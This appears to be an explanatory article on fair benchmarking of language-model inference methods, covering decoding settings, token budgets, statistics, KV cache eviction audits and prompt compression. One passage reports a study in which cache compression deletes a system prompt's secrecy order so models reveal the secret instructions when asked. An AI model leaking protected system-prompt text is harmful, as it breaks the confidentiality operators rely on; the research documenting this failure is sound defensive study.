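# Fair comparison of language-model methods under fixed budgets

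## How a difference in settings becomes a difference in scores

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Researchers propose methods for getting better answers from these models, or getting answers with fewer resources, such as new prompts, longer reasoning, or using less memory while the model runs. They usually evaluate a method by comparing its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, with the score of an older method. A fair comparison under a fixed budget gives both methods the same resources and settings before anyone interprets the difference in their scores.

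A confound is a setting that differs between two compared methods and could itself explain the gap in their scores. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark and varied only the length at which the software cut off each answer. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. If a results table had presented these two runs as different methods, one would have appeared to be 93 percentage points better because of the limit alone.

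### How a model picks the next token

The model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule picks one token to append. The decoding settings are the parameters of that rule.

Suppose four tokens are possible at some step, with probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. Sampling draws one at random with those probabilities. Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature, t, and then converts the scores into probabilities. At t = 1 nothing changes. At t = 0.5 the probability of the top token rises from 0.60 to about 0.85. As t approaches 0 that probability approaches 1, so greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, is also called temperature 0.

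*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1 and samples from the set. With p = 0.8, the first two tokens in the example remain, with rescaled probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A newer rule, min-p, drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability. The last decoding setting is the random seed, the number that initializes the random draws so that someone else can repeat them.

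Evaluators have no common default for these settings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four widely used test programs and found default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0. Some evaluators give every model identical settings, such as the single temperature and length limit in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), while others use the settings each model's provider recommends, as in *Soohak* (2026).

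### What the model keeps in memory

*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model uses all the earlier tokens to generate the next one. Each earlier token has a key, a vector that determines how relevant the token is to the current step, and a value, a vector holding the content it contributes. The model averages the values, weighted by relevance. To avoid recomputing the keys and values at every step, the software stores them in the KV cache, which grows by one entry per layer with each new token.

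The KV cache grows quickly with the length of the text. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that the open model Llama-3-70B needs 0.33 megabytes of cache per token, so a text of 128,000 tokens takes 42 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an 80-gigabyte accelerator chip. The smaller Llama-3-8B needs 0.13 megabytes per token. This is why many methods compress the cache, some by deleting entries and others by storing each number less precisely.

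The compression ratio here is the share of tokens or cache entries removed, so 0.9 means nine tenths are gone. Other papers may define it differently. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) also uses the share removed, but Singh's formula uses the share kept, and Laus and colleagues give a factor (their 5.8× saves about 83% of the memory, without deleting any tokens). A reader who confuses these can mistake a mild setting for a severe one. Singh's larger complaint is that researchers have measured the competing methods on different workloads, hardware and quality scales, so "almost every published number is correct in isolation" but hardly any two can be compared.

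### What an answer costs

Many current models work through a problem in a reasoning trace before they give the answer. Commercial providers often withhold this trace, so outside evaluators pay for text they cannot inspect. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, explains that the company's API does not show reasoning tokens, though they take up room in the model's context and OpenAI bills for them. Anthropic returns either a summary of the trace or an empty field, and charges the same in both cases.

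A token cap limits how many tokens a model may generate. In OpenAI's interface, one cap covers both the reasoning trace and the final output (see the OpenAI developer forum thread *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*). If the trace uses all the allowed tokens, the model returns no answer. A response that the cap cuts off before the model has finished is called truncated, and scoring programs commonly mark truncated responses as wrong.

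Realised cost is the total number of tokens a method consumes across all its model calls for one question. It can be well below the cap, as when a model allowed 2,000 tokens finishes after 300. It can also exceed the cap when a method makes several calls. Self-consistency, for example, samples several independent answers to one question and returns the most frequent. Ten samples of 400 tokens each use 4,000 tokens in total, even though each call stays well under a cap of 1,000 tokens per call. Two methods can therefore run under the same cap and differ in token use by a factor of ten or more.

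In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), models allowed up to $50 worth of tokens per task used 64.7% of it on average. Raising the cap raised scores. But at any one cap, wherever spending and score were significantly related, models scored lower on the tasks where they spent more, because hard tasks use more tokens and still go wrong more often. Plotting score against tokens used without separating the caps could therefore mislead readers about the effect of a larger budget.

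### Splitting the gap

Write s_m(c) for the score of method m at setting c, where c might be a token cap, a temperature or a compression ratio. A paper reports method A at setting c_A and method B at setting c_B. The observed gap is s_A(c_A) − s_B(c_B). Subtract and add the score that A would get at B's setting, and the gap falls into two parts:

s_A(c_A) − s_B(c_B) = [s_A(c_B) − s_B(c_B)] + [s_A(c_A) − s_A(c_B)]

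The first bracket is the method gap, which compares A with B at the same setting. The second is the setting effect, which compares A with itself across settings. Verma's 93 points are entirely a setting effect, because there was only one method.

In an invented example, method A scores 78% with 2,000 tokens and method B scores 74% with 500, so the paper reports a 4-point lead for A. Someone then runs A with 500 tokens and gets 71%. The method gap is 71 − 74 = −3, and the setting effect is 78 − 71 = +7. They add up to the reported +4, but B is the better method at 500 tokens. Nobody could have worked this out from the two reported scores without the extra run.

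The choice of B's setting as the common one was arbitrary, though. Bringing B up to A's setting works just as well:

s_A(c_A) − s_B(c_B) = [s_A(c_A) − s_B(c_A)] + [s_B(c_A) − s_B(c_B)]

Say that B, still in the invented example, scores 76% with 2,000 tokens.

| Invented scores | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 71% | 78% |
| Method B | 74% | 76% |
| A minus B | −3 | +2 |

Now the reported 4 points split into a method gap of +2 and a setting effect of +2. Both splits are correct, but they differ because A gains 7 points from the extra tokens and B gains only 2. They would agree only if both methods gained the same amount. The curves of score against tokens for A and B cross somewhere between 500 and 2,000 tokens. Curves for real models also cross in Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*. When curves cross, there is no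 single method gap. B is better at 500 tokens per question and A is better at 2,000, so naming one winner means assuming a particular budget.

One method can also lead at both budgets. B would have done so if it had scored 80% with 2,000 tokens, and then none of A's reported lead would have come from the method itself.

Some settings can't be held equal across methods because they are part of one method. Self-consistency, for example, needs more than one sample. In such cases, the evaluator has to match the number of tokens actually used and let the rival method use them in its own way.

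### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks recur in the cases that follow.

- GSM8K: 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems in words.
- MATH-500: 500 competition-level mathematics problems.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students with 15 problems per paper.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers.
- RULER: 13 artificial tasks on long texts, which *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) groups into finding planted facts, tracking variables, picking out common words and answering questions.
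- LongBench: 21 tasks on long inputs in six categories, among them question answering, summarising and code completion.

### Chance

Even when methods run at the same setting, their scores are estimates. Another 500 questions of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores, and so would another set of sampled answers to the same questions.

A confidence interval quantifies this uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula. For a share p of correct answers on n questions, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. The 95% means that if one repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. For a model at 77%, the interval is about ±2 points on GSM8K and ±6 on GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on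 GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and on 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant.

On a single 15-problem AIME exam, the same formula gives ±21 points, and even that interval is too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small benchmarks and found that with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all 15 problems right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model's ability were certain. They recommend other formulas for small tests, such as the Wilson interval, which stays sensible at 0% and 100%.

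The easiest way to get a more precise estimate of the difference between two methods is a paired comparison, which compares their results question by question on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, likens an unpaired comparison to comparing two students who sat different years' exams, where the one with 60% may simply have had the easier paper. Suppose the test in the invented example has 500 questions, of which A gets 390 right and B 370. If we treat these results as coming from two separate exams, A's lead of 4 points has an interval from about −1 to +9, so there may be no real difference. But suppose both methods get the same 340 questions right and the same 80 wrong. They then differ only on the other 80, of which A alone gets 50 right and B alone gets 30, and the paired interval shrinks to between 0.5 and 7.5 points.

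Averaging several answers to each question makes it possible to detect smaller differences than pairing alone does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points for an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

Greedy decoding also reduces noise, by removing the random draws, but it can change the expected score. Miller advises against it unless greedy decoding is what one wants to study. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly on a true-or-false test varies evenly from one third to certainty across the questions. Sampling at temperature 1 gives an expected score of 67%. Greedy decoding raises it by 8 points, to 75%, because the model then always answers correctly where its chance was above one half and always incorrectly where it was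 below.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of comparisons. The usual threshold for significance accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists, but across 36 independent comparisons of equally good methods, the risk of at least one false alarm is 84%. Holm's correction requires much stronger evidence from each comparison, starting with a threshold of 5% divided by 36 for the clearest gap. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps declared real. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's correction to a published ranking of nine models from 2024 and earlier on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant. He had only total scores, so he could not run a paired test, which might have found some of the three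 gaps significant.

These tools measure how far chance could have moved a score under the settings in use, so they don't detect a confound. Adding questions can make the problem worse. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines tests in which one model grades another's answers. The usual standard errors, which left out the choice of grading model and the wording of its prompt, were 53% to 70% too small. As the number of cases grew, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value less often, because they narrowed around a value that those choices had already shifted. With 50,000 questions instead of 500, the invented paper could estimate A's 4-point lead to within half a point, but A would still lose by 3 points at 500 tokens.

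## Six cache-compression methods compared at the same compression ratio

Papers on KV cache compression usually report how well a model scores after losing a given share of its cache. In *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (July 2026) tested six published methods at equal compression ratios on the same models and questions. They also varied whether the question was already in the prompt when the software chose what to delete. That setting determined whether SnapKV, the most widely used of the six, did better or worse on average than keeping only the beginning and end of the text.

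### How eviction works

All six methods use eviction, which deletes some cache entries and leaves the rest unchanged. The procedure has four steps.

1. The model reads the whole prompt and fills the cache. Engineers call this pass the prefill.
2. A scoring rule gives each entry a number that should predict how much the model will need it later.
3. The software deletes the entries with the lowest scores until it reaches the budget. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens and a compression ratio of 0.9, it keeps 800 entries per layer.
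4. The model generates its answer using the entries that are left.

The model averages the stored values using attention weights, which reflect each entry's relevance and always add up to 1. Eviction affects the answer by removing a value from this average and raising the weights of the rest. Suppose three entries have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at some step. Evicting the third raises the other two to 0.67 and 0.33, and the average probably moves little. Evicting the first raises the others to 0.75 and 0.25, and the average loses the entry that mattered most. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* uses this rescaling to estimate how far each eviction would shift the model's next prediction. An evicted entry can't be recovered, so a bad score in step 2 can't be corrected later.

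The future attention weights don't exist yet at step 2, so each scoring rule substitutes something the software can already measure.

The simplest rules use only a token's position. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones and deletes everything between. The first tokens are worth keeping because models give them a lot of attention whatever they contain. In *Still*, O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues (2026) ran StreamingLLM with four tokens from the start of the text and filled the rest of the budget from the end.

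Four of the six methods in the audit use attention weights from the prefill to score tokens. H2O adds up the attention each token received from all positions. TOVA uses only the attention from the last token of the prompt. SnapKV uses the attention from the last 64 tokens, called the observation window. AdaKV uses SnapKV's scores but divides the budget unevenly among the attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that each compute a separate weighted average.

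The other two don't use observed attention. Expected Attention estimates how much attention each entry is likely to receive from future tokens. KeyDiff keeps the entries whose keys differ most in direction from the average key, on the theory that repetitive text produces more similar keys than distinctive text does.

### Before or after the question

A long-text benchmark typically supplies a document and a question about it. If the tester puts both in the prompt before compressing, the scoring rule can use the question, and researchers call the setup query-aware. If the tester compresses the document alone and adds the question afterwards, they call it query-agnostic.

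Tests that hide the question during compression match the main commercial reason for compressing a cache. A law firm might load a contract once and ask fifty questions about it. If the software can compress the contract before the first question, it can reuse the small cache for all fifty. If it needs the question first, it has to reread the contract for each question or keep the full cache. Most of the published evidence nevertheless comes from tests with a visible question, according to Luo and colleagues.

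Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had already noticed this problem in *SCBench*, where SnapKV on Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.0 out of 100 on tasks such as answering questions about novels when it had the question, and 9.7 when it didn't. They also plotted the attention weights during a lookup task, and the important entries stayed much the same while the model answered one question but changed considerably with the next. SnapKV was the only eviction method they compared with and without the question, so their results don't show whether other methods depended on the question as much.

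### What the audit found

Luo and colleagues used three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a relative of the Qwen2.5 model trained to reason at length. They tested each method on the same 650 questions, 50 from each of RULER's 13 tasks, on texts with a nominal length of 8,192 tokens. They ran every question at compression ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, once with the question visible and once with it hidden at each ratio. All runs used greedy decoding. Including the uncompressed runs, the tests produced 144,300 records, each matched with another on the same question for paired comparison.

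They also ran StreamingLLM, random deletion, and Knorm as trivial baselines that require almost no computation. Knorm keeps the key vectors with the smallest norms (lengths). They sorted the tasks into three groups (finding planted facts, aggregating information, and following several steps) and tested each group with three models at four ratios, for a total of 36 cells. To meet the minimum standard in a cell, a method had to beat the best trivial baseline there. StreamingLLM was the best baseline in 27 of the 36 cells when the question was hidden.

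The table shows each method's average lead over the best trivial baseline, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. It omits H2O for a reason explained below.

| Method | Lead, question visible | Cells won | Lead, question hidden | Cells won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyDiff | +0.183 | 33 of 36 | +0.171 | 31 of 36 |
| TOVA | +0.198 | 33 of 36 | +0.095 | 21 of 36 |
| AdaKV | +0.154 | 28 of 36 | −0.018 | 16 of 36 |
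| Expected Attention | −0.027 | 15 of 36 | −0.051 | 14 of 36 |
| SnapKV | +0.132 | 25 of 36 | −0.066 | 13 of 36 |

SnapKV beat the best trivial baseline by 0.132 when the question was visible, roughly as one would expect from earlier papers, but fell 0.066 below it when the question was hidden. Only KeyDiff won consistently in both conditions. TOVA was still ahead on average when the question was hidden, but it lost 15 of the 36 cells.

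The order of the five methods changed less than the audit's title suggests. TOVA and KeyDiff swapped first and second place, SnapKV and Expected Attention swapped fourth and fifth, and AdaKV stayed third. Their performance relative to the trivial baselines changed more. Four of the five methods beat those baselines on average with access to the question, and two did without it.

Visibility was the same for both methods within each comparison, so it isn't strictly a confound here. But SnapKV and the trivial baselines swap ranks between the two conditions, as methods A and B did between token budgets in the invented example, so the tester has to choose the condition that matches the intended use.

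The contrast was sharpest when Qwen2.5-7B had to find planted facts with 90% of its cache removed. The uncompressed model scored 0.993. With the question hidden, KeyDiff scored 0.663, TOVA 0.260, StreamingLLM 0.100 and SnapKV 0.077. Making the question visible raised TOVA to 0.500 and SnapKV to 0.230, both still below KeyDiff's 0.663.

Luo and colleagues then tested how much the published methods' overall advantage depended on KeyDiff. With the question hidden, the best of the six published methods beat the best trivial baseline in 34 of 36 cells. Removing KeyDiff cut that number to 25, while removing any other method left it at 34. The comparison also favoured the published methods because there were six of them and only three baselines, which gave them more chances at a high score. When Luo and colleagues averaged over all 20 ways of picking three of the six, the number of wins fell from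 34 to 29 with the question hidden and stayed at 34 with it visible.

### Why the question helps some methods more

The effect of visibility is a method's visible lead minus its hidden lead. It was 0.198 for SnapKV, 0.172 for AdaKV, 0.103 for TOVA, 0.024 for Expected Attention, 0.021 for H2O and 0.011 for KeyDiff. Luo and colleagues found a possible explanation in the source code of the scoring rules.

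SnapKV scores entries by the attention they receive from the last 64 tokens. If the question comes last, it fills that window, so the highest-scoring entries are the ones relevant to the question. If the question is hidden, the window contains the last 64 tokens of the document, which might be the closing lines of a contract, and SnapKV keeps the entries relevant to those lines. AdaKV uses the same window and loses almost as much.

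TOVA relies on a single token, which belongs to the question when the question is visible and to the document when it isn't. H2O sums attention over about 8,200 positions, of which the question makes up roughly 0.4%, so its presence hardly changes the total. KeyDiff's formula has no term for the question at all. (Its effect of 0.011 isn't exactly zero, perhaps because the question's own keys slightly alter the average key, or because the baselines shift a little too.)

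Luo and colleagues hypothesize that the more a method's scoring depends on the question, the more the method gains from seeing it. They don't claim more than that because they have only six methods in a plausible order and didn't measure the relationship between the two quantities. The order is a fairly loose test of the hypothesis, which doesn't explain why SnapKV gained more than AdaKV, since both use the same scorer. Expected Attention also gained 0.003 more than H2O, even though H2O observes the question slightly and Expected Attention doesn't observe it directly.

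A direct test would change only the contents of the observation window. Luo and colleagues suggest replacing them gradually, or compressing with one question and then asking another, but they haven't run either experiment. If they are right, a mismatched question should remove most of SnapKV's gain and have little effect on KeyDiff.

Expected Attention was designed for hidden questions, but it still did worse than the trivial baselines. The audit left out KVzip, another method designed for hidden questions, because it needs several passes over the text and the test program allowed only one. KVzip scores entries by how much they help the model reconstruct the original text.

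### What the equal ratio left unequal

H2O is missing from the table because it ran on different attention code. H2O adds up attention weights, so it ran on the eager implementation, which writes out every weight. All the other methods and baselines ran on sdpa, which doesn't supply the weights. In theory, both implementations give the same results.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the attention implementation affects scores by re-running the uncompressed model, KeyDiff and StreamingLLM with eager attention instead of sdpa. They used Qwen2.5-7B with a hidden question and compared 600 records with their exact sdpa counterparts. Scores were 0.221 lower on average with eager attention (95% interval 0.188 to 0.255), and the uncompressed model's score fell from 0.897 to 0.611. H2O had trailed the trivial baselines by 0.133, so the average drop was large enough to account for its entire deficit.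 Luo and colleagues withdrew their claim about H2O's rank.

They attribute the drop to rounding. The two implementations add 16-bit numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one greedy decoding picks, and every later token depends on that choice. But 29 points is a large drop for rounding to cause on an uncompressed model, and a bug in one of the implementations could produce the same pattern in the records. Either cause would make a comparison across the two implementations unfair. The check covers only one model and omits the three longest tasks because eager attention ran out of memory on them.

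The mismatch had gone unnoticed because the test program identified each run by its model, method, ratio, task and question, but not by its attention code. When Luo and colleagues added H2O, the program skipped the eager runs of the trivial baselines because it already had sdpa runs under the same labels.

The test's length also varied between models, although it appeared fixed, because RULER's 8,192 tokens are counted with one particular tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Luo and colleagues dropped a planned fourth model, Google's gemma-2-9b, because of this. It can handle at most 8,192 tokens, but its tokenizer split the same texts into as many as 10,600. Without any compression, the model scored zero on the seven tasks that exceeded its limit and between 0.907 and 0.925 on the six that fitted. The logs showed no errors, so without the uncompressed run, all seven zeros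 might have been attributed to compression.

Luo and colleagues also retracted an earlier finding that missing data had produced. An early version of their audit covered only three to five of the published methods and lacked 331 records because the graphics card had run out of memory. In that version, whether published methods beat trivial ones seemed to depend on the model. Resampling the questions put the probability of such a rank flip at 1.000 in two of the three task groups. After they filled in the gaps and added the remaining methods, the probabilities for finding facts and for aggregation fell to between 0.000 and 0.252. Four cells still showed a flip, all because of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose leads and deficits there were close to zero. That model scored only 0.285 on the multi-step tasks with its full cache, so compression could not lower its score much.

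Equal compression ratios don't guarantee equal memory savings. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) points out that some researchers test a method by masking entries in a full cache, or by deleting different numbers of entries in different attention heads. These tests measure answer quality, but standard software may not be able to use the resulting gaps to free memory or speed up generation.

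Papers also differ in which entries they count towards the budget. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* includes every entry that a method protects from deletion. Tian, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place*, keep the prompt's opening and the question intact but leave both out of the budget. At their highest compression, 128-fold, a text of 8,000 tokens gets a budget of about 62 entries per layer and head, so a 60-token question would nearly double the number of entries kept. They applied the same budgets to all the methods they tested, so this affects only comparisons with other papers' figures.

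### Natural text

RULER's planted facts are surrounded by very repetitive filler, which could favour KeyDiff because it keeps whatever is unusual. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that KeyDiff's lead would shrink on ordinary prose, then tested this on 16 English tasks from LongBench at compression ratios of 0.5 and 0.75, with the question hidden.

KeyDiff's lead shrank on LongBench. On Llama-3.1-8B, it beat the best trivial baseline by 0.019 at a compression ratio of 0.5 and by 0.055 at 0.75. On Qwen2.5-7B, its margins were 0.072 and 0.088, but Expected Attention overtook it at 0.5, with a margin of 0.084, and TOVA did so at 0.75, with 0.105. On the reasoning model, which scored poorly with or without compression, KeyDiff was slightly behind the baseline. KeyDiff therefore works on natural text, but much of its large lead on RULER came from the filler text in that benchmark.

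Luo and colleagues didn't run LongBench with the question visible, so the check can't show whether SnapKV depends on the question as strongly on ordinary prose as on RULER. They also used only one text length in the audit. They expect the problem to be worse at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, where compression matters more, but they haven't measured it.

### The same ratio on different tasks and instructions

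The audit averages over cells, which can hide how unevenly a given ratio affects different kinds of tasks. In *Semantic Integrity Matters*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran five compression methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 90% of the cache removed. (They define the ratio as the share kept, so their 10% is 0.9 here.) Averaged over the methods, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 68.4% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, but from 79.5% to 51.4% on GSM8K.

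MMLU and GSM8K differ in how much the prompt helps the model. Liu and colleagues gave the model worked examples before each question. Without compression, those examples raised its MMLU score by only 6 points but its GSM8K score by 50. A model that can answer from what it learned in training loses little when most of the prompt is removed, so a benchmark like MMLU can make nearly any compression method look harmless.

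Even on GSM8K, the drop in score depended on the number of examples in the prompt. At a compression ratio of 0.9, the average score fell by 35% of its original value with eight examples and by 94%, to less than 5% correct, with one. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer prompts contain more redundancy. Keeping a tenth of a short prompt also leaves very few cache entries.

Long-text benchmarks can understate the damage to arithmetic. In the same study, H2O at a ratio of 0.9 lost 4.4 points on LongBench and 34.4 on GSM8K. ChunkKV, which keeps or deletes whole runs of neighbouring tokens, lost 1.0 point on LongBench and 13.8 on GSM8K. Scores on long-text benchmarks can also fall sharply. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* reports that on Qwen3-8B, SnapKV at a ratio of 0.9 lost 17 points on LongBench and 42 on RULER with 16,000-token texts.

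The ranking of methods can also depend on the task. Among the five methods that Liu and colleagues averaged, H2O came last on GSM8K at a ratio of 0.9 and first on HumanEval's programming problems. It led HumanEval by only three problems out of 164, so its first place could be luck, but it solved 16 more problems than StreamingLLM, which had beaten it on GSM8K.

Eviction can preserve one instruction in a prompt and erase another. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before every user's message. Each prompt contained an order to keep the instructions secret, followed by a task instruction such as a required format. They compressed only the system prompt, so the scoring rules had no access to the user's message.

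As the compression ratio rose, the models continued to follow the task instruction well but began to reveal the secret text when asked for it. The scoring rules had kept many more cache entries from the task instruction than from the secrecy order. For example, if a 100-token secrecy order is followed by a 100-token task instruction, StreamingLLM at a ratio of 0.5 keeps the first 4 tokens and the last 96, which leaves 4% of the secrecy order and 96% of the task instruction.

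Reversing the order of the two instructions shifted much of the damage to the task instruction, though not symmetrically. Knorm came closest to deleting equal shares of both instructions, but performance still suffered because it deleted the wrong entries within each. At very high compression ratios, leaks became less frequent because the models had lost the text they would have leaked, so a tester who looked only at leakage could mistake the drop for a recovery.

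Chen and colleagues tried a correction called fair eviction. It applies the scoring rule to each instruction separately and keeps the same share of each, so the example above would retain 50 tokens from each instruction. To measure the benefit, they averaged the gain in following the task instruction and the reduction in leakage, both on a 0-to-1 scale, over ratios from 0.4 to 0.7. On Llama3 8B, StreamingLLM improved by 0.22 and SnapKV by 0.05. H2O's improvement of 0.006 was smaller than its stated uncertainty. The method needs someone to mark where each instruction begins and ends, and it assumes all instructions matter equally.

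### When a visible question is the right test

Tests with a visible question suit a service that reads and compresses the document again for every question, and Luo and colleagues don't claim that such tests are mistaken. SnapKV's lead of 0.132 is a real advantage in that setting, where a scoring rule that ignored the question would discard useful information.

Their objection is that this kind of service gains little from compression, because it repeats the expensive prefill each time. The gain is larger for longer answers, since the model rereads the cache for every token it generates. Liu and colleagues timed a prompt of 4,096 tokens with an answer of the same length on a single graphics card. SnapKV cut the total time by 7%, from 175.5 to 163.5 seconds. A smaller cache also uses less memory during generation, which can matter more than speed when the card is nearly full.

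New methods continue to rely on the question. Tian and colleagues, writing in August 2026, use the question's tokens to estimate which parts of a text are relevant, and their method came first in 25 of 32 test settings. Those results apply to someone with one question per document. They don't show how well the cache would serve a second question, which matters to a law firm that wants to reuse it. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* reports a similar limit. Its method scores entries by their effect on predictions at the end of the prompt and offers no guarantee for later questions.

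Testers can also report both conditions, as *ResKV* (2026) does at ratios from 0.6 to 0.9. Each of its comparisons uses the same number of retained entries and the same underlying scoring rule. Reporting both lets readers look up the figure for their intended use, but testers have to run every experiment twice.

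## Compressed prompts and reasoning: the ratio requested and the ratio achieved

Cache eviction can meet a budget exactly, but methods that shorten text are less predictable. A method asked to remove half the tokens may remove 45% of them, or only 11%. If two methods get the same request but remove different amounts, the achieved ratio is a confound, because the method that removes less keeps more information and may score higher for that reason.

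### How prompt compressors delete tokens

A prompt compressor shortens the input before the answering model reads it. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues, 2026) tests LLMLingua, the best-known family of compressors. The original version uses a small language model to compute the probability of each token given the text before it. A token with probability P carries −log₂ P bits of information, so a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit and 1/16 gives 4. The compressor deletes the tokens with the fewest bits, which are the easiest to guess, such as "America" after "the United States of". LLMLingua-2 instead uses a trained classifier to estimate the probability that each token is worth keeping.

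The original LLMLingua often misses its target compression ratio. It works through the prompt in segments of fixed size and can leave an incomplete last segment uncompressed. Kummer and colleagues found an average error below 0.05 on prompts of 100 tokens but above 0.15 on prompts longer than 8,000, so when asked to remove half of such a long prompt, it might remove 35% or 65%. LLMLingua-2 stayed close to its target at every length they tried.

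Some compressors don't take a ratio. One method in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) keeps every token whose estimated probability exceeds a threshold, so it removes more from some prompts than from others. The ratio also varies when a compressor has a fixed target length. In *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (2025), LLMLingua's outputs averaged between 312 and 417 words on all six datasets, while the inputs averaged from 341 to 6,424 words. It removed about 9% of the words on the dataset with the shortest inputs and 95% on the one with the longest. Kummer and colleagues set a target of 3,000 tokens on LongBench, which removed 73% on average but only 21% on one news-summarising task. They advise against judging compression by that task.

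General-purpose language models miss the requested ratio by more when they compress the text. In *Cmprsr*, Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025) asked 25 of them to rewrite texts at a given length. When asked to shorten GSM8K prompts by 90%, the small open model Qwen3-4B shortened them by only 54%. The answering model then got 67% of the problems right, compared with 1% when LLMLingua-2 had shortened the prompts by 88%.

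### One ratio in three notations

Papers state compression as the share removed, the share kept or a factor such as "8×". Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DAC*, suggest a factor of about 8 for users who can accept some loss. A factor of 8 keeps 0.125 of the tokens and removes 0.875. In general, a factor f keeps a share of 1/f and removes 1 − 1/f. Factors can make small changes in the share removed look large. Going from 8× to 16× removes only another 6.25% of the original tokens.

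The same term can mean different things in different papers. Zhao and colleagues use "compression rate" for the share kept, so 0.2 means heavier compression than 0.5. Kummer and colleagues do the same, but use "compression ratio" for the factor by which the text shrinks. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026), a study of tokenizers, uses "compression ratio" for the number of characters per token.

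An average reduction also depends on how it is calculated. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *TL;DR* that their method removed 44.9% of a 7-billion-parameter model's output. That figure is the average of the percentage reductions on six benchmarks, which ranged from 81% on easy arithmetic to 7% on AIME. The sum of the average output lengths fell by 30%, because the hard problems account for most of the tokens.

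### Equal token counts in the DAC study

DAC is a prompt compressor that scores each token by a weighted sum of its information and the attention it receives from other tokens. It deletes tokens in up to 15 rounds and recalculates the information each time, since removing a token can make the next one harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues compared it with both versions of LLMLingua and with Selective-Context, which deletes whole phrases that carry little information. Some of these methods vary their compression ratio with the prompt, so they adjusted each method's target ratio until all the methods left about the same number of tokens.

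For DAC, the small open model Qwen2-0.5B compressed the prompts and Qwen2-7B answered the questions. The table gives the average score on 12 LongBench tasks and the accuracy on GSM8K, and shows the paper's compression ratios as the share of the prompt removed.

| Method | LongBench, 0.5 | LongBench, 0.8 | GSM8K, 0.5 | GSM8K, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective-Context | 33.50 | 30.18 | 61.33 | 60.12 |
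| LLMLingua | 33.73 | 30.81 | 72.86 | 65.73 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 36.43 | 31.31 | 67.85 | 66.49 |
| DAC | 37.76 | 32.63 | 74.37 | 67.85 |
| No compression | 46.94 | 46.94 | 75.21 | 75.21 |

DAC leads in every column, though LLMLingua beat it by 0.7 points on BBH, another set of reasoning tasks, at a ratio of 0.5. Nearly all of DAC's 1.33-point lead over LLMLingua-2 on LongBench at 0.5 comes from TREC, a classification task on which DAC scored 50 and LLMLingua-2 scored 35. On the other eleven tasks, DAC's average lead is 0.09 points. At a ratio of 0.8, the lead is spread more widely across tasks, and DAC is ahead by 0.8 points without TREC.

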